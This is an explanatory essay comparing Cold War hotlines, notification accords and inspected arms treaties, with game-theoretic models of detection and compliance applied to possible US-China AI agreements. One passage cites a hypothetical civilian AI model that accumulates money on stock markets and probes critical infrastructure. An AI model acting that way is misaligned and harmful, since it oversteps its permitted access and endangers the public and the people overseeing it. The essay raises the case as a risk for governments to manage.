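# Risk-Reduction Accords Without Verification and Arms Limits for AI

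## What are risk-reduction accords, and how do they differ from arms limits?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made two kinds of military agreement. A *risk-reduction accord* is an agreement to communicate, notify each other or behave predictably, so that accidents and misreadings do not lead to war. The best-known example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. An *arms limitation* agreement, unlike a risk-reduction accord, caps, bans or reduces weapons. A series of treaties from 1972 onwards did this for missiles and missile defences. The main risk-reduction accords gave neither side a right to inspect the other. The limitation treaties all contained rules for checking compliance, and under the later ones, inspectors went into missile bases and to factory gates.

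One explanation of the difference is that hotlines and notices need no inspectors because each side gains by complying. A government has its own reason to report an accident with one of its nuclear weapons, since hiding it risks a mistaken attack on itself. But it may gain an advantage by secretly building more missiles than a treaty allows, so its rival wants proof that it has not done so. On this view, accords on hotlines and notices are *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep them, given what the others do, without an outside enforcer. Neither the United States nor China would readily admit the other's inspectors to its data centres, but if this explanation is right, they could still begin with agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that require none. The explanation is a hypothesis, however, and testing it requires looking carefully at what the agreements demanded.

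### What counts as checking

*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether the other party is complying. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, writing on limits to missile defences and space weapons, held that a state has verified compliance when it could reliably detect non-compliance. Finding no violations is therefore weak evidence of compliance if the means of detecting them are poor. There are two main methods of verification. *National technical means* are a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and seismometers, which need no access to the other side's territory. *On-site inspection* is agreed access by foreign or international inspectors to a party's facilities.

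A *confidence-building measure* is a step meant to reduce mistaken fears, such as a notice, a data exchange or a rule of conduct. Many risk-reduction accords consist only of these measures, though limitation treaties contain them too.

"Without verification" here means that the parties agreed on no procedure for checking compliance. They may still be able to detect a breach. A ship's captain knows whether the other ship kept its distance, and early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch whether or not notice was given. Such an accord might therefore hold because complying benefits the parties or because cheating would be obvious, and these two explanations are easy to confuse.

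### The agreements and their duties

Nine agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of them from well after the Cold War, make up the two families.

| Agreement | Date | Main duty | Agreed means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-reduction accords** | | | |
| Hotline memorandum | 1963 | Keep a direct link working; deliver messages promptly to the head of government | None |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | 1971 | Notify the other side at once of nuclear accidents and unexplained warning signals that could lead to war | None; consultations |
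| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | Keep ships and aircraft at a safe distance; simulate no attacks | None; yearly review |
| Launch-notification agreement | 1988 | Give 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile | None; consultations |
| **Arms limitation agreements** | | | |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Start no new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles; cap those on submarines | National technical means |
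| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Deploy missile defences in two small areas at most (one under a 1974 protocol) | National technical means |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection |
| START | 1991 | Reduce and limit long-range nuclear arms | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection |
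| New START | 2010 | Deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection |

The hotline was a telegraph circuit, not a telephone line, with a radio circuit in reserve, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Moscow sent messages in Russian and Washington sent them in English, and each government supplied the other with four sets of printing equipment for its own language and a year's spare parts. Each side had to keep its end of the link running and deliver incoming messages to its leader, but leaders did not have to send messages, answer them, or tell the truth in them.

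Eight years later the two governments agreed on some of the messages the link should carry. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, each party must notify the other immediately if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation, or if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. It must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other party. The first two duties apply only where the occurrence "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and the agreement leaves each party to decide whether it could. The promise to guard against accidental or unauthorised use is looser still, since each party maintains and improves its safeguards "as it deems necessary".

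The Incidents at Sea Agreement is more specific, because it grew out of particular encounters. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped each other, and ships and aircraft had made threatening movements against the other side. The Federation of American Scientists lists the resulting rules, which include a ban on simulated attacks and a requirement to give notice, generally three to five days ahead, of actions dangerous to navigation or flight. It also notes that the agreement does not directly affect the size or weaponry of either navy. Of the four accords, this one came closest to having a procedure for reviewing compliance. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, quotes provisions for exchanging information on collisions through naval attachés and for annual consultations. A joint committee was also to consider whether fixed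 distances between ships would be workable.

By the 1980s several agreements touched on missile launches, but none covered them all. The 1971 duty to give notice applied only to launches towards the other party. The naval agreement required warnings about closed areas of sea, but these did not have to identify the hazard as a missile. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) extended notice to all launches of intercontinental missiles from land and ballistic missiles from submarines. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a launch from a submarine at sea, a government may name just a quarter of an ocean, or a sea or bay, apparently so that the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The government also decides how large an impact area to declare. A notice stays valid for four days, and a government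 does not have to report a cancelled launch.

Arms limits have to be drafted differently from risk-reduction accords, because someone has to count the weapons. The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972), one of two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), allowed the United States up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The parties promised not to enlarge their missile silos "significantly", and then had to specify that any increase could be no more than 10 to 15 percent. They could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own definition and expected the Soviet Union to take it into account.

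The other product of the talks, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), contains the same verification article almost word for word. Each party uses its own national technical means, does not interfere with the other's, and does not deliberately conceal what the other is trying to observe. Neither agreement provides for inspectors, so inspection did not distinguish arms limits from agreements to give notice in 1972. The first limits differed from the hotline in having agreed rules for checking from a distance.

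The INF Treaty introduced on-site inspections. Under the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), each side could make 20 short inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, or 185 in all. Further inspections confirmed the initial data and observed the missiles' destruction. Each side could also permanently monitor the gates of one plant, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The rules for destruction required the chassis of an American Pershing II launcher to be sawn into two roughly equal pieces, away from any assembly joint, so that nobody could bolt it together again. The treaty covered 2,692 missiles, according to Atomic Archive's summary, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

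START applied inspection to long-range forces. New START followed, with a regime that the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes as less costly and complex. New START still depended on counting rules. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of State's *New START* (2010), a deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry, while a missile counted for the warheads actually mounted on it. Inspectors could visit missile, submarine and air bases to check the declared figures. New START expired in February 2026, but the launch notices agreed in 1988 continue, as Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports.

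### One aim, two methods

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, set out a theory of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), before any of these agreements existed. Michael Krepon's *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes their three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to minimise the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to curtail the violence of war if it comes. On this view, arms limits share the aim of preventing war with risk-reduction accords. Fewer weapons might or might not serve the three aims, and Schelling and Halperin allowed that arms control could involve more of some weapons as well as fewer. They also allowed that it could proceed by tacit understanding or unilateral step as well as by treaty.

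Arms control was a deliberate break with disarmament, whose supporters saw weapons themselves as the main cause of war. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, recounts that some of them considered Schelling and Halperin traitors to the cause. He also writes that the meaning of "arms control" later narrowed, as years of negotiation between the superpowers led the public to expect a formal treaty, inspections and an enforcement mechanism. Larsen himself thinks arms control does not always need any of the three.

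The wide definition fits how governments spoke at the time. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament", although it did not reduce either side's weapons. The ABM and INF treaties both list a lower risk of war among their purposes. The ABM Treaty restricts defences, but according to its preamble, these limits would help to curb the race in offensive missiles. Risk-reduction accords and arms limits thus share an aim but differ in method. A risk-reduction accord changes what each side knows about the other's forces, or how those forces behave when they meet, whereas an arms limit changes the forces themselves.

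### Mixed cases

The families also overlap in practice. Working groups under the SALT delegations drafted the Accidents Measures Agreement, and the launch notices of 1988 began as part of the draft START treaty before the two governments signed them separately. START later included the notices again and required a party announcing a flight test to also state the radio frequencies on which the missile would transmit data about its performance, and whether the data would be encrypted. The original notices were meant to prevent alarm, and the additions also helped the other side study the missile.

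Data exchanges in limitation treaties also mix reassurance with verification. A declaration of how many missiles are at a base may reassure a rival, but its main function is to give inspectors a number to check. One article of New START, however, resembles the 1971 agreement. Under it, a party whose actions might look ambiguous, for instance because it is raising the readiness of its forces, takes steps to reassure the other, which may include telling it in advance. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) set up communication centres to lower the danger of accidental war, and these soon carried notifications under the INF and START treaties as well as launch notices.

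It is therefore better to classify individual duties than whole treaties. A useful test is whether a duty would still make sense if there were no cap on weapons. For example, warning of a missile test would still make sense, but reporting that a launcher had been sawn up would not.

### The same distinction for AI

A *frontier model* is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers produce one through a *training run*, a long computation on many specialised chips that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a vast body of examples. The amount of calculation this takes is the *training compute*, which is often proposed as the quantity to cap. An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a frontier model, that pursues a goal through many steps, such as running programs or sending messages, with little human direction. An *AI incident* is a harmful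 or dangerous event caused by an AI system's failure, misuse or unintended action. Governments have no agreed threshold for what qualifies.

Ruhl (2024) argues for risk-reduction accords in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. He imagines an American autonomous craft losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that whatever the craft does next is unintended. In another scenario, a civilian model in a third country begins to accumulate money on stock markets and probe critical infrastructure, and the two governments have minutes to act together. Ruhl proposes an agreement modelled on the 1971 agreement, with notices of major training runs and new military AI systems instead of missile launches. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is the same kind of accord. The 1971 agreement is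 a closer analogy for the hotline than for the notices, because a missile launch is visible from space and a training run takes place indoors.

Governments might also want limits when they are caught in what Larsen describes as the security dilemma, in which each state assumes the worst about a rival's new military programme and responds with one of its own. Two governments in such a race over AI might both fear a system that neither could reliably control, yet neither would want to stop alone. A message about the system would not make it safe, so they might prefer a cap on training compute or a ban on some capability, provided that each could tell whether the other was complying.

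## Why would a rival keep an agreement that nobody checks?

No court can order a great power to keep its word. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that states still act on common interests, through tacit understandings as well as treaties, and asked why they do so in some cases and not others. The answer depends largely on what each side would gain by breaking an agreement while the other kept it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to write down these gains.

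Enemies can have reasons to agree because some outcomes are worse for both. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described most interesting international conflicts as variable-sum games, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Only a war of extermination would set two states wholly against each other. This was less obvious at the time than it may seem now. John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a minister in Britain's Labour government, told Schelling that until he read the book he had thought of conflict and common interest as separate things that happened to exist side by side.

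### Three games

In the tables below, two states choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is for the state choosing the column.

In a *coordination game*, the players mainly need to match each other. For example, when two ships approach head-on, each captain can steer to his own right or left.

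| | Steer right | Steer left |
|---|---|---|
| **Steer right** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Steer left** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two captains whose ships are meeting head-on do not care whether the rule is to steer right or left. But once both expect to steer right, a captain who steers left hits the other ship. Steering right is then an *equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing course alone. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, argued that agreements of this kind enforce themselves. As the text is reprinted in Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), a party that departs from such a rule "hurts only itself". If it does depart, it does so openly, to push the other side towards a rule it prefers, so an inspector would have no hidden violation to find.

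Agreeing on the rule can still be hard. When two cars reach a crossroads together, both drivers want to avoid a crash and neither wants to wait. A rule that Cadillacs always go before Volkswagens would prevent the crash just as well as a rule that the car on the right goes first, but Volkswagen owners would have reason to object.

In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, both players prefer the same outcome, but seeking it is safe only if the other player does too. In the traditional story, hunters can catch a stag together, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. For states, complying might mean keeping bombers on the ground during a crisis.

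| | Comply | Break |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Break** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that expects the other to comply gets 3 by complying and only 2 by breaking the agreement, so it has no reason to cheat. If it expects the other to break the agreement, it gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being the only one to comply. Mutual compliance and mutual breach are therefore both equilibria. Stein gives extradition as an example. Some states hand over fugitives on an informal understanding that others will do the same. Others want a treaty solely for assurance, because they doubt how a foreign government will behave when the request comes.

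This game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma* if a state that breaks the agreement while its rival complies gets 5 instead of 2.

| | Comply | Break |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Break** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Breaking the agreement now gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other state does: 5 rather than 3 if the other complies, and 1 rather than 0 if it does not. Two states that reason this way end up with 1 each, though both would prefer 3. Stein called the remedy *collaboration*, as opposed to coordination, and held that it needs formal rules and some means of catching cheats. His example was the SALT agreements. The parties have to define cheating and be able to detect it, which is why the 1972 negotiators had to define a "significant" enlargement of a missile silo as a percentage. In a note added to the 1990 reprint, Stein disputed the standard view that arms issues are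 prisoner's dilemmas, because states may care more about being ahead than about their absolute gains. Whether an AI race has these payoffs is equally disputable.

Two critics warn against relying too heavily on this classification. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the one problem of cooperation, because coordination problems behave very differently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, went further and doubted that governments face one kind of problem or the other, since they nearly always have to bargain over terms and then enforce what they agreed. Even with a duty to announce missile launches, governments can disagree about how many hours' notice to give and how precisely to state the location. Fearon allows that a very few agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, may largely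 enforce themselves, but he expects some incentive to renege in most. If he is right, even when an accord looks like a coordination game, one has to ask how much a party could gain from cheating and how likely the other side is to notice.

### How much detection does a promise need?

Suppose two states deal with each other over many rounds, each of which might be a year. While both comply, each receives *R* per round. A state that cheats receives *T* in that round, and the other side detects the breach at the end of the round with probability *q*. If it does, the agreement collapses and each state receives *P* in every later round. Each state values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

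A state that always complies can expect

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

If it cheats once, it receives T now. From the next round on, it faces collapse with probability q and continued cooperation with probability 1 − q. Its total is

T + d × [qP + (1 − q)R] / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Since R / (1 − d) is the same as R + dR / (1 − d), most of the terms cancel, leaving

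dq(R − P) / (1 − d) ≥ T − R.

On the right is the immediate gain from a breach, and on the left is the expected loss of future cooperation. Solving for q gives the chance of detection that the agreement needs:

**q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / [d(R − P)].**

Planning to cheat repeatedly does not change the condition, because a state that escapes detection faces the same choice in the next round.

With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the results depend heavily on T.

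| Payoff from cheating (T) | Immediate gain (T − R) | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | None |
| 5 | 2 | About 11% |
| 20 | 17 | About 94% |
| 50 | 47 | More than 100%, so impossible |

The row for T = 2 is the assurance game and the row for T = 5 is the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, an 11 percent chance of detection each round would be just enough to deter cheating, even though a state that kept cheating would on average get away with it until the ninth round. Stein wrote that each party must be able to spot the other's cheating immediately, but on these numbers slow and patchy detection would be enough if the prize is modest. Even certain detection at the end of each round can support an agreement only while the prize is no larger than T = 21.

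The chance of detection an agreement needs also depends on d, the weight a government gives the next round relative to this one. If d is 0.5, the agreement with T = 5 needs certain detection. If d is 0.99, even an agreement with T = 50 needs only about a 24 percent chance. A government that expects to fall soon, or expects its rival to, is therefore a poor partner for any agreement that relies on future penalties. Stein doubted that such penalties could have much effect in international politics, because states can disappear and the fear of exploitation is so strong.

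Fearon reaches a similar result by a different route. In his model the other side always discovers a breach, but only after a delay, and then both sides stop cooperating for ever. In the notation used here, his condition for an enforceable agreement is

rΔ ≤ ln[(T − P) / (T − R)],

where Δ is the delay before the other side detects the breach and responds, r is the rate at which states discount the future, and ln is the natural logarithm. With the same payoffs and the same weight on the future, an agreement with T = 5 can survive a delay of about six and a half rounds. With T = 20 the longest tolerable delay is just over one round, and with T = 50 it is about four-tenths of a round. If a round is a year, the last agreement is possible after all, so long as the victim can discover the breach and respond within five months. The table makes it impossible only because there the response always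 comes a full round late. Fearon adds that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, there would be no gain from reneging and no problem of enforcement.

All of this assumes that the victim can still retaliate after detection. If a breach gives the cheater a decisive lead, the victim may discover it but be unable to respond. In the formula, the cheater's payoff after exposure, P, would then be higher than R, and even certain detection would not deter it. The formula also leaves out the victim's own loss, the 0 in the tables, because the cheater does not bear it, but the victim will consider that loss before signing. If a single breach would be ruinous for a government, it may sensibly refuse even an agreement that its rival would probably keep.

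False alarms from ambiguous evidence can weaken an agreement even when both parties are honest. Suppose that in one round out of twenty, a compliant state is wrongly thought to have cheated and the agreement collapses. Compliance is then worth less because it does not reliably preserve the agreement. With T = 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11 to 21 percent.

Fearon's model also implies that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable, so the agreements they sign tend to be ones they can enforce. A good historical record of compliance with signed accords is therefore weak evidence of how unsigned ones would have fared. A long future makes cheating less attractive, but it may also delay agreement, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms if they will enjoy them for longer.

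### Doing without inspectors

The formula includes a chance of detection but doesn't require inspectors, so an accord might work without them for any of three reasons. First, a breach may bring no gain (T is no higher than R), so nobody needs to detect it. Second, a breach may be so obvious that the other side notices it without searching. Third, the other side may be able to watch from outside by national technical means. This is less reliable than the second case, because someone has to search and the side being watched may hide what it is doing.

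Stein would call an accord self-enforcing only if a party gains nothing by breaking it. The harm from a breach must be immediate and self-inflicted. He contrasts this with the usage of the economist Lester Telser, who also calls an agreement self-enforcing if a party keeps it for fear of how others will respond later. The broader definition used so far covers both kinds. The difference still matters in practice, because a state can see that cutting its own telephone line is foolish without knowing anything about its rival, whereas fear of a response depends on the rival finding out and being able to act.

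A government gains almost nothing by breaching a hotline agreement. If it let its end of the line decay, it would lose its own means of reaching the other leader in an emergency, and the other side would discover the failure the next time it tried to use the line. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a better link, and according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, they updated theirs in 1971 to include two satellite circuits and several terminals in each country. Yet their common interest had not been enough to create the hotline in the first place. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) recalls that some people were astonished to learn that no such line already existed, when anyone could telephone his mother 3,000 miles away. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines* recounts that the idea had been raised without success as early as 1958, and that the two governments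 acted swiftly only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had confronted their leaders with the prospect of nuclear war.

A government might skip a launch notice to keep a test quiet or to alarm its rival during a quarrel. But the rival could mistake an unannounced missile for the start of an attack, and both governments would suffer the consequences. The launch would also be hard to hide from a rival that already watches for missiles day and night. The accord therefore depends on breaches offering little gain and being easy to detect. A false notice would be more dangerous than a missing one, because a government could use it to pass off an attack as a test. No penalty under the accord would deter a government that had already decided on nuclear war, so the recipient protects itself by continuing to track the missile after reading the notice.

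A rule against dangerous manoeuvres is harder to explain by mutual benefit alone. A captain who cuts across a rival ship's bows may drive it away from something it came to observe, or make its crew look timid. The situation resembles *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Stein notes that an agreement for both to swerve does not enforce itself, since a driver who is sure the other will swerve does better by going straight. Captains still have reason to keep the naval rule, because the other ship's crew sees every breach and its government can complain or respond in kind.

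Responding to a breach is harder here than the formula assumes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that stops cooperating with a cheat is acting in its own immediate interest. In chicken, answering recklessness with recklessness may sink both ships, so the threat to do so is hard to believe. A complaint through a naval attaché is a much milder penalty, but a navy can be expected to carry it out. It may also be hard to establish that a breach occurred, because two crews can agree that their ships nearly collided and disagree about which of them caused it. In the formula's terms, the chance of detecting a close encounter is near 100 percent, but the chance of establishing a breach is lower.

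Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, helps with this last difficulty. It argues that rivals who rely on tacit limits need simple ones, based on differences of kind rather than degree. Both sides could recognise a ban on any use of nuclear weapons in a limited war far more easily than a ban on those above a certain size. The same reasoning favours a fixed distance between ships over a duty to keep a "safe" one, though a captain who wants to harass his rival would then know exactly how close he could sail without breaking the agreement.

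The essay also gives two examples of restraint that each side watched from outside. American and Soviet bombers on patrol stayed behind certain lines, and each government could presumably monitor this to some extent. The two governments had also stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or inspections. Schelling thought that both had probably kept to this, "except possibly for the most easily disguised tests". In his view, the main sanction was that each would resume if the other did. The Soviet Union resumed testing openly in September 1961. The moratorium gives some support to the idea that rivals can keep a limit without inspectors, but it lasted less than three years. Its end shows that restraint based on each side's interest can stop as soon as one side's interest changes.

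Schelling also saw a difficulty with providing better evidence. In proving its strength, one side may reveal more than is safe, including where the other should aim. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman later put this trade-off into a formal model of arms control.

An accord may also stop enforcing itself when circumstances change. Stein describes how countries once claimed any free radio frequency within agreed bands and registered it with an international board. Each wanted a clear signal, so each had reason to avoid a channel already in use. As the number of states grew and the bands filled up, some newcomers had to either use an occupied channel or not broadcast at all. They preferred a jammed channel to none, hoping the other broadcaster would give up, and they demanded a planned division of frequencies. The rule had worked through coordination but now needed something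 closer to enforcement, although broadcasting itself had not changed.

### When mistrust is enough

The formula assumes that both states are already complying. In the assurance game, the difficult part is reaching that point. If a state believes that the other will comply with probability *p*, complying gives it an average payoff of 3p, and breaking the agreement gives it 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Complying is better only when p is more than one half. A state that thinks the other will probably not comply will therefore break the agreement, even though it would prefer that both keep it.

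The more a state would lose by complying alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will comply. Suppose that the state that complies alone receives −10 instead of 0, because it has left its forces exposed to an attack. It now needs to be about 92 percent sure that the other side will comply. A doubt of one in ten is therefore enough to stop cooperation, even though neither state gains anything by cheating a partner that complies. Each may also doubt whether the other trusts it, and conclude that even a peaceful rival will break the agreement out of fear.

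Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, sets out the most serious version of this problem. If striking first brings a large advantage and a state believes war is likely, it may attack even though it would prefer peace, because it thinks it will otherwise be attacked. Its preparations frighten the other side, which then prepares too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Notices and rules of conduct can help in a way that the formula does not capture, because they give a frightened government some evidence that its rival is behaving normally. This evidence is useful even if the rival never wanted to cheat.

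Such reassurance has its limits, because some rivals really are aggressive. Many historians have attributed the war in 1914 to threats and insecurity, though Jervis thinks the history is more ambiguous. He contrasts it with the 1930s, when Britain tried conciliation and war came anyway. A government facing an aggressor may need credible threats more than reassurance. But Jervis points out that an aggressive state can stumble into a war it does not want, so measures against accidents may help even when two states are in deep conflict.

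Schelling thought that rivals in an assurance game did not have to trust each other before they could agree. Their common interest in avoiding an accidental war "does not depend on trust and good faith", he wrote, and pretending to trust each other might stop them from seeing clearly what that interest was. Ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. In the assurance game, a state needs confidence about what the other will do, and a good understanding of the other's interests may supply this better than belief in its honesty.

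### What is a hotline message worth?

Sending a message over a hotline takes almost no effort. This hardly matters in the coordination game, where a captain who signals that he will steer right has every reason to mean it, because he gains only if the other ship acts on the signal and he then does as he said. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to comply is not by itself evidence that a state will comply, because a state that intends to cheat also wants the other to comply and will make the same promise.

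Promises are open to doubt even in the assurance game, where both sides prefer mutual compliance. A state that intends to comply gains if the other complies, but so does a nervous state that has decided to break the agreement, since it receives 2 if the other complies and 1 otherwise. Both would therefore say that they intended to comply, and the recipient cannot tell from the message which kind of state sent it. Communication may still help by drawing both sides' attention to the outcome they prefer.

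The problem is most acute in the emergencies that governments build hotlines for. Suppose one missile is on its way, and the government in its path puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 1 in 100. It then receives a message saying the launch was an accident. A government that had suffered an accident would send this message, but so would an attacker that wanted to delay the response. If both were certain to send it, the chance of an attack would still be 1 in 100. But suppose the message includes details the recipient can check, such as where the missile will fall and that no others are being prepared, and an attacker's details would prove correct only one time in ten. If the details do prove correct, the chance of an attack drops to about 1 in 1,000.

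A message informs the recipient only as far as the two sides' interests overlap, unless it contains something a liar would find hard to supply. Overlap may be enough even between rivals. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) cites the Russian diplomat Kartsov, who said that Russia gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria after Bismarck warned that Germany needed Austria for the balance of power and would not permit a death-blow against it. The Russians could judge for themselves whether Germany had such an interest. The warning also put Russian goodwill at risk, which Germany was unlikely to do for a bluff it did not need. Kartsov's account is one participant's testimony and cannot show that the warning alone decided the matter, but it is a plausible example of a rival believing a private message.

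A government can sometimes persuade an adversary better by addressing someone else. Schelling recommended speaking seriously to another serious audience and letting the adversary overhear. When a government explains itself to its own legislature to get money for its forces, it has a purpose besides impressing the enemy, and lying would hurt it at home. A private hotline message lacks this advantage, but it is faster and lets leaders admit things they would not say in public.

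In Schelling's hardest case, the Soviet leaders send a message during a nuclear war acknowledging their guilt and offering to surrender, when a pause of one hour could give one side a military advantage. The Americans could do enormous harm by believing a false offer or ignoring a true one. Schelling asked what the senders could do to prove that they meant it, and whether anyone had the equipment to check.

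For less desperate emergencies, he suggested that some Russians live at strategic points around the United States, ready to look at whatever had caused the alarm and report home through channels that Moscow trusted. They would have to be there before the crisis began, since there might be no time to choose them, train them and fly them in.

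## Did the Cold War accords without inspection hold, and did they change anything?

All four risk-reduction accords outlived the Soviet Union. Neither Washington nor Moscow has withdrawn from any of them, while the arms limits of the same period have all ended. This is roughly what we would expect if each side gains by keeping such accords. But an accord can last for decades without changing what either government does, so the fact that these have lasted is not alone evidence that they helped.

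### The hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline during a war on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message that morning, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson sent carrier aircraft to the scene. Soviet and Egyptian observers might have thought the United States was joining the war, so he told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president.

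In his message of 10 June, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would act, with military force if necessary, unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria within hours. Johnson answered that Israel was about to stop, and he moved the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day. It is hard to say how much the messages contributed, because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and the fleet's movement was also a signal.

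Leaders have not always used the hotline in a crisis. In October 1973, during the next Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned through his ambassador in Washington that he might intervene alone. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to demand that they leave. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, and the troops stayed for nine years. Ruhl counts both the 1967 war and the Afghan invasion among the crises in which leaders used the line to try to calm matters. Only the *Liberty* message dealt with the problem the hotline was built for, an action that the other side could easily have misread. Faster communication could not resolve the dispute over Afghanistan, because the invasion was deliberate.

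### Accidents and false alarms

Much less is known about the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, and the best-known false alarm of the period may count against it. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) recount in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that one colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report the alarm to his superiors as a real attack. The agreement's duty to report unidentified objects might seem to have applied, but the Soviet Union is not known to have told the United States anything, and the public learned of the episode only after the Cold War.

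The Soviet government's silence about the error may not have been a breach, since each party judges the risk of war for itself and Petrov made his decision before anyone above him had reacted. The government also feared an American first strike, and reporting the error would have revealed that its satellites were unreliable. Governments have more reason to explain an accident the other side can see than to report one that would otherwise go unnoticed, and outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many unnoticed accidents there were.

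A message sent in 2001 was much closer to what the drafters had in mind. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, which might have alarmed Moscow. The military link from the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the State Department communication centre set up by the 1987 agreement. He gave the new alert level and said that the move was "not directed at Russia". A framed copy of the message hangs in the centre, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023).

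The message probably spared some Russian officers an anxious hour, but Russia would very likely have understood the alert without it. People around the world had watched the attacks on television, and relations between the two countries were fairly good. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day, to offer help.

### Ships and aircraft

Any effect of the Incidents at Sea Agreement should be easier to see, because navies meet often and a change in their behaviour is visible within a few years. David Winkler, a former US Navy commander, is the agreement's main historian. McKinney (2019), in *Book Reviews*, summarises Winkler's account of encounters before and after 1972.

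More than a hundred airmen died in the 1950s, mostly during American flights along or inside Soviet borders to locate radars. These flights became less common after 1960 without any agreement, because satellites could do much of the work. Then the Soviet Union built a large ocean-going fleet, and dangerous encounters moved to the sea. American and Soviet warships scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan in 1967. In May 1968, according to Pacific Forum, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed while making low passes over the American carrier *Essex* off Norway.

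The United States had proposed talks two months before that crash, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. Winkler thinks the Soviets welcomed the talks because they feared that their own young and inexperienced officers might start a superpower confrontation. If so, the agreement gave Soviet admirals a way to restrain their own captains as well as American ones.

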